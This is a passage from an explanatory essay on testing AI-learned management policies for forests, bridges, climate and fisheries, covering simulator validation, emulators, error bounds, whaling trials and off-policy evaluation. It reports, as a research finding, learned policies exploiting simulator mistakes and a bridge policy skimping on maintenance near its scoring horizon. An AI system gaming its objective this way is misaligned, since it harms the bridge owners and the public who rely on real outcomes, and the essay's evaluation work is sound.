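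Lu and colleagues scored the models by how much they reduced the squared error compared with giving every bridge the same average rating, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement. The fuller model scored 0.27 in 2000 and 0.15 in 2014. The age-only model began slightly lower, at 0.24, but was just ahead in the last two years. This is weak evidence that simple models predict better in the long run, because the final gap was only 0.006 and the fuller model stayed ahead throughout for substructures (the piers and other supports). It is better evidence that predictive skill falls with time, and that the model that best fits old data may not be the best choice for a distant forecast.

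Even a low score may be good enough to plan a budget across thousands of bridges, where individual errors partly average out. An error in the deterioration rate itself does not average out. Suppose that bridges leave a condition class at 4% a year, but a simulator uses 5%. The share still in the class after t years is 0.96^t in reality and 0.95^t in the simulator:

| Years | Leaving at 4% a year | Leaving at 5% a year |
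|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 77% |
| 40 | 20% | 13% |

After five years, the 4% and 5% rates give similar results. With 100 bridges, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 4 percentage points, roughly the size of the gap between the two results, so the inspectors could not tell which rate was right. After 40 years, the 4% rate leaves about 50% more bridges in the class than the 5% rate does.

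With 1,000 bridges, the typical chance variation would fall to about 1.2 points, and five years of inspections would probably separate the two rates if the bridges deteriorated independently. But data from young bridges can't show whether the rate stays constant as they age, however many bridges are inspected. *Bridge maintenance management based on routine inspection data* notes that older bridges tend to deteriorate faster even with regular maintenance. If the rate were 4% for the first 20 years and 8% for the next 20, only 8% of the bridges would remain after 40 years (0.96^20 × 0.92^20), even though the constant-rate model would have matched the first 20 years perfectly.

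*Comparison of Markovian-Based Bridge Deterioration Model Approaches*, which uses two Texas datasets to compare several models based on yearly probabilities, reports that assumptions of this kind get little scrutiny in practice. The length of the records is also a limit. The national models in the Federal Highway Administration's *Bridge Condition Rating Forecast* use 36 years of inspections, from 1983 to 2019, while some new bridges are designed to last 100 years.

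### Why the past says little about new management

All these tests compare a simulator's predictions with what happened under past management. An AI policy is interesting mainly because it would act differently, and a simulator that matches the past well may still be wrong about the effects of unfamiliar actions.

Two very simple forest models show how this can happen. In both, a fixed amount of carbon grows each year and a fixed share of the standing stock dies. The stock settles where growth equals death, which is yearly growth divided by the share that dies:

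- Model A: 2 tonnes per hectare grow and 1% dies, so the stock settles at 2/0.01 = 200 tonnes
- Model B: 4 tonnes per hectare grow and 2% dies, so the stock settles at 4/0.02 = 200 tonnes

Anyone who tested the models on the total carbon in old, unfelled forest would find them equally good. Now suppose a new policy fells the forest every 40 years. Starting from bare ground, the stock after 40 years is:

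- Model A: 200 × (1 − 0.99^40) ≈ 66 tonnes
- Model B: 200 × (1 − 0.98^40) ≈ 111 tonnes

Model B makes the policy look two-thirds more productive. Measurements of growth, deaths or young stands would show which model is right, but more measurements of total carbon in old forest would not.

Real simulators show a similar pattern. Eckes-Shephard, Argles and colleagues, in *Demography, dynamics and data* (2025), ran nine forest models at sites in Finland, Poland and Panama, removed all the trees, and simulated at least 420 years of regrowth. The models reproduced the carbon in mature forest but tended to overestimate growth and underestimate death rates. Some of the modellers had calibrated their models to data from the sites. At the Finnish site, the models' initial regrowth ranged from 0.03 to 0.60 kilograms of carbon per square metre a year, a twentyfold difference. The recovery curves still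 stayed within the range of the observations, so the data could not rule out the extremes. The speed of regrowth matters a great deal for a policy that changes the rotation length.

Evaluators often have to leave management out of their tests because the records describe it badly. The Californian researchers dropped stands with any sign of treatment because the inventory did not record thinning precisely enough to simulate. Lu and colleagues followed earlier practice and deleted inspections in which a bridge's rating had improved, assuming that someone had repaired it without recording the work. This filtering cut their fitting data from 63,439 observations to 20,643. It makes sense for studying deterioration, but the resulting models contain no evidence about the effects of repairs, which Moayyedi and Yang had to assume.

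Experiments that apply different treatments side by side are much more informative. The Swedish thinning experiment included unthinned plots and several kinds of thinning, and Heureka's growth predictions broadly matched the differences between them. But the developers had derived the equations for thinning response from that same experiment, so the match partly reflects calibration. For pine, Heureka also overestimated growth more in the unthinned plots than in the thinned ones. The difference was small, but such an error can change the ranking of treatments, because it makes leaving a stand unthinned look better than it is. A policy trained in the simulator may even learn to exploit such errors, because training reinforces whatever scores well there.

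Evaluators can also test how a model responds to its inputs. Mahnken and colleagues compared how daily photosynthesis responded to temperature, sunlight and dry air in the models and in the measurements. Most models reproduced the general patterns, but they tended to predict too much photosynthesis when the air was very dry. That error might have little effect on past averages but matter a good deal in a hotter, drier future. Many practitioners seem to share this concern with how models work. In the survey by Eker and colleagues, 79% rejected the idea that output matters more than structure when a model is used to explore future scenarios. Older stands elsewhere that have already had the new treatment can also provide evidence, if they are similar enough.

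### Learned climate models outside their training climate

Training an AI policy can require hundreds of thousands of simulated years, which would take too long to run on a detailed climate model. Researchers therefore train emulators, which are fast learned approximations of simulators. An emulator has less physics built in than the model it imitates, so it may fail when conditions differ from its training data.

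*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) evaluated several kinds of emulator by training them on data from one season and testing them on every season in the same region. The more the test conditions differed from the training conditions, the worse the emulators did, across regions and types of emulator. The paper concludes that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. A change of season is only a stand-in for climate change, but the data needed to check the predictions already exist.

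Constraining a simulator to learn causal structure seems to help it predict conditions unlike those it was trained on. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) describes an emulator trained on the pre-industrial climate, with constraints meant to make it learn a sparse set of causal links. The paper compares it with versions trained without some of those constraints. All of them did about equally well on pre-industrial data, so testing only in that climate would have given little reason to prefer the fully constrained version. That version did better when started from the conditions of a much warmer climate. However, the comparison covered only the next time step, and small errors can build up over a simulated century.

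Some tests of emulators in unfamiliar climates may be less demanding than they appear. Many emulators learn from the output of physical climate models, which modellers have already run for a range of future emissions. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) warns that if the test scenario belonged to the pool of simulations used in development, the emulator may already have encountered similar futures. The researchers avoided this by training only on the historical period. They also point out that climate change can alter how conditions relate to their effects, as well as making some conditions more common. A forest emulator could face this problem if, for example, trees responded differently to a dry summer once the air contained more carbon dioxide.

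Emulators can also be tested on past climates. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026), researchers ran an ocean emulator for 100 simulated years and checked whether it reproduced the difference between the pre-industrial ocean and that of the mid-Holocene, around 6,000 years ago. They chose conditions within the range of the training data as a first step before trying more extreme ones. They argue that where there are no observations, developers must show that the emulator's ocean behaves in a physically consistent way, as well as that its average error is low. The emulator was scored against CESM2, a conventional climate model, so the scores don't account for any differences between CESM2 and the real ocean.

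## Testing the policy inside many simulated worlds

Once a simulator has passed its checks, the evaluator can run the policy inside it. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses an action based on simulated measurements, the simulator computes the result, and the next measurements include the effects of that action. A computer can repeat this for thousands of rotations with different weather, growth rates and prices.

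A good score in such a test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers usually found the policy by searching for a high score in the same simulator.

### A search for high scores also finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose developers compare 1,000 policies that would all earn 50 points in a real forest. The simulator is right on average, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 1,000 scores will be about 66, so developers who pick that policy and report its score will overstate its value by about 16 points. With ten policies, the overstatement would be about 8 points, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse. Reinforcement learning tries many variants of a policy, and their errors are related, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but searching more variants still increases the overstatement.

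Real simulators also have systematic errors, and training can steer a policy towards them. For example, a simulator might leave out storm damage in extremely dense stands. If foresters rarely let stands get that dense, a hindcast won't reveal the omission. But a policy trained to maximise timber will move towards those stands, because the simulator predicts the most timber there.

### How a 1% error can grow over 80 years

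A simple bound limits how much damage a given error can do. Suppose that each year's reward is between 0 and 1, so the total over H years is at most H. Suppose also that the simulator's rewards are correct but its probabilities of moving from one state to another are slightly wrong. The usual measure of this error is total variation, the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event. If 6% of stands burn each year in reality and 5% burn in the simulator, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.01. Let e be the largest yearly error for any state and action.

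The simulated and real forests start out identical. After one year their probabilities differ by at most e, after two years by at most 2e, and after t years by at most te. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves this step, adding that the difference can never exceed 1. As rewards are between 0 and 1, the expected reward at that point is also wrong by at most te. The first reward comes before anything has changed, so it has no error. The error in the total is therefore at most:

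0 + e + 2e + … + (H − 1)e = eH(H − 1)/2

Dividing by H, the most a policy can earn, gives e(H − 1)/2. For e = 0.01:

- over 10 years, 0.01 × 9/2 = 4.5% of the maximum
- over 80 years, 0.01 × 79/2 = 39.5% of the maximum

The possible error in the total grows with roughly the square of the horizon. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this is why some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. Such short simulations are little help in evaluating a planting policy whose effects take decades to appear.

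These figures are worst-case limits, and for long horizons they are higher than necessary. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that such a sum can count the same misplaced probability more than once. They instead track the overlap between the simulated and real probabilities. At least a share 1 − e of it survives each year, so at least (1 − e)^t is left after t years. With e = 0.01, this lowers the limit over 80 years from about 40% to 31%.

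Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches the limit, which shows that it cannot be lowered further without extra assumptions. The forestry equivalent is a simulator that omits a 1% yearly chance of permanent, total loss. It would predict 80 good years for a stand that would have about 55 on average. A modeller could easily make this kind of mistake by leaving out a rare event that does permanent damage, such as the thawing of frozen ground.

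Most errors do less harm. Some make the forest look better and others worse, so they partly cancel, and a stand that is too thin in the simulation at year 10 may have caught up by year 60. However, e is the largest error anywhere, including in states that nobody has measured, so an evaluator cannot simply use the average error from a hindcast. The simulator may also have the rewards wrong. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) therefore separates errors about what an action yields in a given state from errors about which states occur.

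The policy that scores highest in the simulator can be worse than the best policy by up to twice the largest scoring error. Suppose every score is within 10 points of the policy's true value. The best policy is worth 70 but scores 60, while another is worth 51 but scores 61. The developers pick the second policy, which is worth 19 points less.

### Checking where the policy goes

The simulator errors that matter for a particular policy are those in the states the policy reaches. Developers can check for these errors after training, especially if they trained the policy on a fast emulator and still have the slower simulator it approximates.

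*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lassen, Agriesti et al., 2025) tests emissions policies in a simulated climate. The researchers used CICERO-SCM, a simple climate model that converts emissions of 40 gases and other pollutants into global temperature. Each simulated year takes about 0.4 seconds, and learning a policy for several countries at once can take ten million one-year steps, or about 46 days of computing. The researchers therefore trained an emulator of the model on 20,000 emissions paths, and it ran about 1,000 times faster on a graphics processor.

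Before any policies were trained, the emulator was trained as a precaution on paths that changed the yearly growth of five kinds of emissions by up to 7.5%. The simulated countries could change it by at most 5%, which made it hard for a policy to produce conditions outside the emulator's training data.

After training, they took 1,000 of the emissions paths that the policies had produced and replayed them in CICERO-SCM. The most accurate emulator had an average error of about 0.0004 °C on ordinary test paths and no larger an error on the policies' paths. Another type of emulator had an error of 0.0007 °C on ordinary paths but 0.0021 °C on those produced by policies for four countries. The second error is still tiny, but it is three times as large as the first, and testing only on ordinary paths would not have revealed it. The emulators and CICERO-SCM also ranked at least 99% of pairs of paths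 in the same order by total warming, with later years weighted slightly less.

In a simpler version of the problem, the researchers could train policies directly on CICERO-SCM, and these behaved much like the ones trained on the emulator. They say the replay test is not a formal guarantee. It also cannot reveal errors in CICERO-SCM. The researchers kept the model's physical settings fixed, so the policies never encountered a climate more sensitive to emissions than the standard one.

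Another remedy is to calculate a policy's risks exactly. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a policy to maintain three bridges on a shared budget for 20 years, then applied model checking, which adds up the probabilities across every state the policy can reach instead of estimating them from sample runs. The calculation covered 27,856 states and took under a minute. The chance that at least one bridge would fail was 3.55%, although a perfect policy could have reduced this to zero. The chance that the budget would run out was about one in a million, a risk that a few thousand sample runs would almost certainly have missed.

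Gross then tested whether the policy skimped on late maintenance, since a collapse after year 20 would not affect its score. Gross changed the policy's input so that the date always appeared to be in the last four years. The chance of failure rose to 7.5%, which confirmed that the policy had learned to do less maintenance near the end, a pattern the total score would not have revealed.

Developers can reduce this problem by running the simulation past the policy's last decision. Lassen and colleagues' policies made their last choices in 2050, but the researchers simulated the climate for 15 more years and counted the damage in the final score.

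Model checking gives exact results only for the model being checked. Gross made up many of the deterioration rates and says that the absolute figures should be treated with caution. The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of bridges. But behaviors such as skimping near the end are part of the policy, and could well appear on real bridges too.

Engineers can also check a policy by reading it, if it is simple enough. The one-line rule that Moayyedi and Yang extracted for steel girders chooses between light maintenance and repair every year. It never leaves the girders alone and never replaces them, even if all of them are in the worst condition. An engineer would probably question that, and could trace it partly to the model's assumptions. In the model, light maintenance reduces the yearly chance of slipping out of the best condition from 6.19% to 1%, at a tenth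 of the cost of a repair. If maintenance is less effective in reality, the rule may be a bad one.

Engineers can also add requirements to a readable rule. Moayyedi and Yang added an agency requirement to rehabilitate the girders whenever more than 10% of their length was in the worst condition. The average cost fell by about 2%. That drop may be chance, but the safeguard did not make the policy noticeably more expensive. They warn against using the policies on real bridges until the owners have examined the assumptions.

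### The whaling rule that people tested for a simulated century

One of the most thorough examples of closed-loop testing involves a whaling policy written by people. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, paused commercial whaling in the 1980s, partly because scientists could not calculate safe catch limits with existing methods. Whale populations change slowly, surveys of them are inaccurate, and old catch records may be wrong. The Commission's scientists spent eight years developing a new procedure centered on the Catch Limit Algorithm, a fixed rule for calculating a yearly limit from catch records and survey counts.

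Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, describe how it works. The algorithm contains a very simple population model with three unknowns: how productive the stock is, how much of the original population is left, and how far the surveys over- or undercount. For each combination of values, it calculates a limit:

catch limit = 3 × productivity × (share left − 0.54) × current population

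The limit is zero if 54% or less of the original population is left. Suppose there are 10,000 whales and productivity is 0.02. If 80% of the original population is left, the limit is 3 × 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.54) × 10,000 = 156 whales. If 60% is left, the limit is 36.

Nobody knows the true values, so the algorithm weights each combination by how well it fits the surveys. This produces a probability distribution of possible limits, and the final limit is a chosen percentile of that distribution. At the 40th percentile, for instance, the algorithm gives a 40% probability that the right limit is lower. The algorithm also gives the survey data only a sixteenth of their normal statistical weight, so an unusual count changes the limit less.

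The scientists tested the algorithm on simulated whales. The simulation was more detailed than the model inside the algorithm, and tracked the whales' age and sex. Each run began with 30 years of past whaling. The simulation then usually produced a survey every five years, with random errors. The algorithm received only the survey results and the catch records, never the true population. It set a catch limit, the simulated whalers took that many whales, and the simulation moved on to the next year. In the original trials this continued for 100 years.

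The developers repeated the test under many different assumptions. These are the ones in the selection of trials that Aldrin and colleagues ran again in 2006:

| Assumption | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Starting population, as a share of what the habitat can support | 99%, 60%, 30% and, in one trial, 5% |
| Largest sustainable yearly catch, as a share of the population without calves | 1% or 4%, and about 0.6% in three trials |
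| Survey counts | Right on average, 50% too low or 50% too high |
| Records of past catches | Accurate, or half the true catch |
| Sudden disasters | None, or one that halves the population every 50 years on average |
| What the habitat can support | Constant, doubling over 100 years or halving over 100 years |
| Time between surveys | 5 or 10 years |

They ran each trial 100 or 400 times with different random errors. For each version of the rule, they recorded the average catch, how much it varied from year to year, the lowest population and the final population. They looked at bad runs as well as typical ones, for example by reporting the population level that only 5% of runs fell below.

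The developers tuned how cautious the rule was using one trial, in which the population was almost untouched but slow-growing. They adjusted the percentile until the median population after 100 years reached a target, usually 60%, 66% or 72% of what the habitat could support.

Aldrin and colleagues found that 100 years was too short. When they ran the same three versions for 300 years, the populations ended at 73%, 74% and 76%. The differences were much larger at year 100 because the whales were still recovering from a recent low point. The percentile also matters less as surveys accumulate, since the range of plausible limits narrows. They proposed tuning the rule over 300 years and adjusting the multiplier of 3 in the formula instead of the percentile. In a few trials the population was still changing appreciably after 300 years.

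The short test's error favored the whales, which ended up more numerous than the target. But a population could just as well have looked healthy in year 100 while still declining, and the test would have missed the harm. Experts made this mistake despite eight years of work, partly because longer simulations required too much computation for the computers of around 1990. For a forest policy, it would be sensible to run the simulation until the results stop changing, even if that takes several rotations.

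*The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2024) reports that the Commission adopted the procedure in 1994 but had not yet used it. Norway did use the algorithm, with the 52nd percentile, to set its catch limits for minke whales in the northeast Atlantic. Aldrin and colleagues consider anything above the 50th percentile questionable in principle, because greater uncertainty could then raise the catch. Scientists developed the algorithm about 35 years ago, so experience with real whales cannot yet confirm even the 100-year results.

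Scientists have since used the same approach, known as management strategy evaluation, for many fisheries. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues report in *Management strategy evaluation* that South Africa was the first to choose fishing rules this way, for anchovy and later sardine, and had by then done so routinely for its major fisheries for about 20 years. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States have also used it. They emphasise that the test includes feedback. A forecast with a fixed catch overstates the risk, because real managers would cut the catch if surveys showed a decline.

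Evaluators can use this method without knowing how a rule works inside. Givens, in *Strike Limit Algorithm optimisation*, notes that a rule for the related problem of aboriginal whaling could be a complete "black box", since the Commission's scientists would judge it mainly by its performance in simulation. In principle, evaluators could test a neural network the same way. A learned policy needs more protection against exploiting the simulator's mistakes, because training searches much more extensively than a group of scientists could by hand.

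### Choosing when nobody agrees on the probabilities

Tests in many worlds often produce no overall winner. One policy does best if the climate stays mild and another if it turns harsh, and experts may disagree about which is more likely. Here is an invented example:

| | Mild future | Harsh future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A earns | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Policy B earns | 80 | 60 | 20 |

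Regret is the difference between what a policy earns and what the best available policy would have earned in the same future. In a mild future, A is the best policy and earns 100, while B earns 80, so B's regret is 20. In a harsh future, B is best and earns 60, while A earns 20, so A's regret is 40. An owner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose B, and doesn't need to know how likely each future is.

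An owner who is willing to use probabilities may choose differently. If p is the probability of a mild future, A has the higher expected value when:

100p + 20(1 − p) > 80p + 60(1 − p)

This simplifies to 20p > 40(1 − p), or p > 2/3. When p is 90%, A is worth 92 on average and B 78. Minimising regret would still lead to B even if a mild future were 99% likely. That seems too cautious for an owner with many separate stands and good evidence about the climate. Minimising regret is easier to defend when the harsh outcome would be irreversible or the probabilities are little more than guesses.

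A stranger weakness of regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes Policy C, which earns 130 in a mild future and nothing in a harsh one. The largest regrets are now 40 for A, 50 for B and 60 for C. To minimise the largest regret, the owner should switch from B to A, although neither policy has changed. A developer could therefore make a favourite policy look better by adding a suitable option to the comparison.

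In robust decision making, a broader approach to the same problem, analysts run each policy through many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and only then ask how plausible those conditions are. In the example, the experts would only have to say whether the probability of a mild future is above two in three, so people who put it at 30% and 60% could agree on B.

### The tester chooses the worlds

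Whether a policy passes depends on which worlds the testers include. If they leave out severe droughts, a policy that would fail in one can still survive thousands of other worlds and look safe. In a 2011 critique discussed by Punt and colleagues, Kraak and colleagues argued that fisheries testers often chose which uncertainties to include quite arbitrarily. For example, some European tests did not account for where the fish were. For southern bluefin tuna, developers initially overlooked the possibility that past catches were larger than reported, although the whaling trials had included it.

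Punt and colleagues agree that testers will miss things, so they recommend starting from a standard list of factors that have caused trouble elsewhere, such as biased surveys, sudden die-offs, a changing environment and managers who ignore the rule. Testers should leave a factor out only if there is clear evidence that it does not apply. Punt and colleagues also recommend making the range of worlds wide enough that new data will usually narrow it. If later measurements keep falling outside the range, it was too narrow.

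They also recommend dividing the worlds into two sets. Testers choose a policy mainly by its results in the more plausible set, and use the other set to check whether the policy still behaves acceptably in unlikely conditions. They should rank the worlds by plausibility so that one far-fetched disaster does not decide the result. This brings back some of the judgement about probabilities that using regret was meant to avoid, but in a form that others can inspect and dispute.

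Simulations can't test a policy against a possibility that nobody has thought of. In 1998, US managers adopted a simulation-tested rule for Pacific sardine that set the catch partly by the water temperature at a California pier. By 2013, scientists had found that temperatures at the pier no longer followed the same trend as most offshore measurements, and a revised rule followed in 2014. Punt and colleagues conclude that it is probably a mistake to leave even a well-tested rule on "autopilot" for many years. They recommend regular reviews and written provisions for exceptional circumstances in which managers may override the rule.

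If developers train a policy on the same simulated worlds that evaluators use to test it, a good result may show only that the policy has adapted to those worlds. Evaluators could withhold some worlds from training, including a few built with a different simulator. They could also invite people who oppose the policy to propose worlds in which they expect it to fail. A local forester who remembers a bad storm may think of a scenario that the modellers missed.

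## Estimating a new policy's results from old records

Management records describe real forests and bridges, so they avoid the simulator's errors, but they show only what happened under the old management. Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy (the behaviour policy) to estimate what another (the target policy) would have achieved.

### Reweighting the records

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which managers happened to act as the new policy would. At each decision, the evaluator takes the probability that the target policy would choose the recorded action (p) and divides it by the probability that the behaviour policy would choose it (b). Multiplying these ratios over all H decisions gives the record's weight:

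weight = (p1/b1) × (p2/b2) × … × (pH/bH)

estimated value = average of (weight × result) over all records

Suppose foresters decide twice whether to thin a stand, and in the past they thinned half the time at each decision, at random. A new policy would thin 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 whenever the record shows thinning and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 whenever it doesn't. Here are four invented records, one of each kind:

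| First decision | Second decision | Result | Weight | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Thin | 100 | 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 | 256 |
| Thin | Leave | 70 | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 | 44.8 |
| Leave | Thin | 60 | 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 | 38.4 |
| Leave | Leave | 50 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 8 |

The past foresters averaged 70. The last column averages 86.8, which is the estimate for the new policy.

The method needs no model of how trees grow, and its errors average out to zero over many sets of records. It does need coverage, which means the behaviour policy must sometimes have taken every action that the target policy might take, as Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists two further standard assumptions. The recorded result must be the one that the recorded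 action produces, and among cases that look alike in the records, the choice of action must be unrelated to how each case would have turned out. Foresters don't record the probability that they would thin a stand, so the evaluator usually has to estimate b.

### Why long horizons defeat the method

Now suppose the new policy always thins. The four weights become 4, 0, 0 and 0, so only the first record counts. If past managers chose between two actions at random and the new policy is deterministic, each extra decision halves the share of records that match it:

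| Decisions | Share of records that match |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 16 (every five years for 80 years) | 1 in 65,536 |
| 40 | 1 in about 1.1 trillion |

With 1,000 records of 10 decisions each, there is a 38% chance that no record matches the new policy on all 10 decisions, and the estimate is then zero. If exactly one record matches, it gets a weight of 1,024, and the estimate is roughly that stand's result. The zeros and overestimates balance out over many sets of records, but an owner has only one set.

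Researchers call this the curse of horizon. It depends on the number of decisions, not the number of years, so it can arise for a hospital patient whose doctors revise the treatment every four hours as well as for a forest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the exact variance of the estimate rises from 2.8 with 4 decisions to 5.8 billion with 64. When the variance was measured from 100,000 simulated runs, it came out lower for 64 decisions than for 32, although the true variance is higher. The runs responsible for most of the variance were so rare that they were missing from the sample. A narrow error bar can therefore mean that the most important records are missing.

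A common adjustment, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This limits the influence of a single huge weight, but the variance still grows exponentially with the horizon, according to *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens and Thomas, 2022).

The curse is much milder for a policy that stays close to existing practice. If the new policy is at most 1% more likely than past managers to take any action, the largest possible weight after 80 decisions is 1.01^80 ≈ 2.2. With a 10% limit, it is about 2,000. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) is part of a line of work that focuses on such "adjacent" policies for this reason. Old records are therefore more useful for evaluating a modest revision of the thinning guidelines than an AI policy that departs from them at every step.

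### Repairs and their assumptions

One fix is to weight each reward using only the ratios for the decisions that came before it, since thinning in year 50 can't affect income in year 30. These per-decision weights help with early rewards but do little for a final harvest, which depends on every earlier decision and is therefore still weighted by the product of all the ratios.

Discounting late rewards can keep the variance under control, but the condition is strict. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that the variance grows no faster than the square of the horizon if the largest ratio times the discount factor is at most 1. With a decision every five years and a discount rate of 3% a year, the discount factor is 1/1.03^5 ≈ 0.86, so this bound applies only if no ratio exceeds about 1.16.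 In the thinning example with a deterministic policy, the ratio is 2.

Another fix is to weight states, the situations managers face, instead of whole histories. The evaluator estimates how much more often a stand of a given age and density would occur, and receive a given action, under the new policy than under past managers. Jiang and Xie illustrate the benefit with a problem that has one state and two actions, which past managers chose between at random. Almost no long record matches a deterministic policy throughout, but about half of the individual decisions do, and an evaluator who weights states can use all of them.

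This only works if the recorded state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Two forest stands of the same age and density may grow differently because heavy machines once compacted the soil under one of them, and the records may not mention it. According to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, efficient methods exist when the records include all the states that carry long-term effects. Otherwise the variance of general-purpose methods usually grows exponentially with the horizon. The evaluator must also estimate the state weights, and errors in those estimates can bias the result.

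Neither repair always reduces the variance. Liu and colleagues constructed three problems with only two decisions each. In one, the variance was 0.23 with whole-record weights, 0.27 with per-decision weights and 0.32 with state weights, even though the state weights were exactly right.

A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose every stand costs 1 after the first decision and earns 1 after the second, so every record totals zero. Whole-record weighting multiplies that zero by the record's weight, so it always gives the right answer. Per-decision weighting gives the cost and the income separate weights, so they no longer always cancel. If the behaviour policy is random and the target policy is deterministic, the cost gets a weight of 0 or 2 and the income a weight of 0 or 4. A quarter of the records then give −2 + 4 = 2, another quarter give −2, and the rest give 0.

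The advantage of state weights is more dependable over long horizons. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of whole-record weights grows exponentially with the horizon under mild assumptions, while the variance of state weights grows no faster than the square of the horizon if the ratios stay bounded. This second result assumes that the evaluator knows the state weights exactly.

A third approach avoids long products of ratios by fitting a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state and action. The value of a 40-year-old stand is its income over the next five years plus the value of the 45-year-old stand it becomes. The evaluator starts with a rough guess at the values, uses this relation to calculate a better estimate for every recorded step, fits a new function to those estimates, and repeats.

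However, the fitted estimates can diverge even with unlimited data and a set of candidate functions that includes the correct one, a known result that Jiang and Xie describe. The usual guarantee requires Bellman completeness, which means that applying the update to any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. Adding more functions can break this condition, so a more flexible model may do worse. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the bias from a poor fit is generally hard to measure from the data.

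Doubly robust estimators combine predictions with weights. For a single decision, the estimate from each record is:

predicted value + weight × (actual result − predicted result)

Suppose thinning earns 100, but the model predicts 90. Past foresters thinned half of the stands at random, and the new policy always thins. A thinned stand has a weight of 2 and gives an estimate of 90 + 2 × (100 − 90) = 110. An unthinned stand has a weight of zero and gives 90. The average is 100, which is correct despite the model's error. Importance sampling alone would give 200 and 0, which have the same average but ten times the spread.

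Jiang and Li apply this correction at each decision in a series, working back from the last. If the evaluator knows the past managers' probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. If the probabilities have to be estimated, the result still approaches the right answer with enough data, provided that either the probabilities or the predictions come from a correct model. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) applies the same idea to state weights.

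The name "doubly robust" can suggest more safety than the method provides. Jiang and Li show that the variance may stay large even with perfect predictions, because the correction multiplies chance differences in the results, such as storm losses, by the weights. Both models can also be wrong at once, which is quite likely if the records leave out something relevant to both. The evaluator must also keep some records out of the policy's training, or the test will favour the policy.

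Bossens and Thomas suggest ignoring decisions that hardly affect the result. If only 5 of 40 decisions matter, one record in 32 will match the new policy on those 5, whereas only one in a trillion would match on all 40. Ignoring the other decisions reduced the variance in their experiments, but someone has to identify the unimportant decisions correctly, usually from the same records.

### The Oregon wildfire study

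The search for fire policies in an Oregon national forest shows how an evaluator can reuse stored experience on a large problem. *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The forest map has about one million pixels, each with 13 variables that affect how fire spreads. After each choice to fight a fire or let it burn, the simulator calculates the fire's spread, tree regrowth and the timber harvest. Simulating one century can take up to seven hours. The search evaluated each candidate policy on 30 centuries, which could have taken almost nine days per candidate to simulate.

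The researchers instead simulated 360 policies in advance, for one century each, and stored every step. They then assessed new policies with Model-Free Monte Carlo (MFMC), which stitches stored steps together. MFMC finds the stored state and choice most similar to the current state and the new policy's choice, then uses the stored result, including the next state. It removes that step from the database so that the same run can't use it twice, then repeats the search from the new state until it reaches year 100.

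Stitching works poorly when states have many variables. Almost no stored fire closely resembles the current one in landscape, wind, humidity, temperature and location all at once, and the number of stored runs needed for good matches grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The researchers therefore left the weather and the location of lightning strikes out of the matching. Neither depends on the state of the forest or on earlier decisions to fight fires, so any random draw of them is equally valid. Their version, MFMCi, matches landscapes by year and seven summary measures, such as tree height and the amount of fuel. It takes the weather stored with the matching landscape, uses the new policy to choose an action in that weather, and looks up the result.

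The method requires a stored result for both choices at each fire. If the database contained only what managers did, the method would have to search until it found a fire where the managers' choice matched the new policy's. Suppose managers let fires burn only in wet weather. A search for fires left to burn would then return mostly wet days, and letting fires burn would look safer than it is. To avoid this bias, the researchers simulated both choices at every stored fire.

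The method was tested on three policies by comparing its medians for 20 quantities, such as burned area and firefighting costs, with the medians from 30 runs of the full simulator. In all 360 stored policies, the choices depended on the weather and the date.

- The first test policy used the same two factors and fought about 60% of fires. Every method reproduced it well, even picking stored centuries at random.
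- The second fought every fire in the northern half of the map and none in the southern half. Ordinary MFMC stayed inaccurate however many steps the database contained, while MFMCi improved quickly. A version of MFMCi with only one stored choice per fire caught up at about 40,000 stored steps.
- The third let fires burn until at least 30% of the landscape had a high fuel load, then fought all of them. Here the one-choice version had an advantage, because it could switch to a stored century in which managers fought every fire.

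The first result is a warning about easy tests. If the new policy resembles the old ones, even a useless method can look accurate.

In the companion study, McGregor and colleagues also compared the estimated rewards of their best policies with at least 50 runs of the full simulator. The estimates were consistently too high, as expected after a search for high scores, but all fell within the middle half of the simulated results. This is a fairly loose standard because, if the results followed a bell curve, an estimate could be almost five standard errors from the average of 50 runs and still pass.

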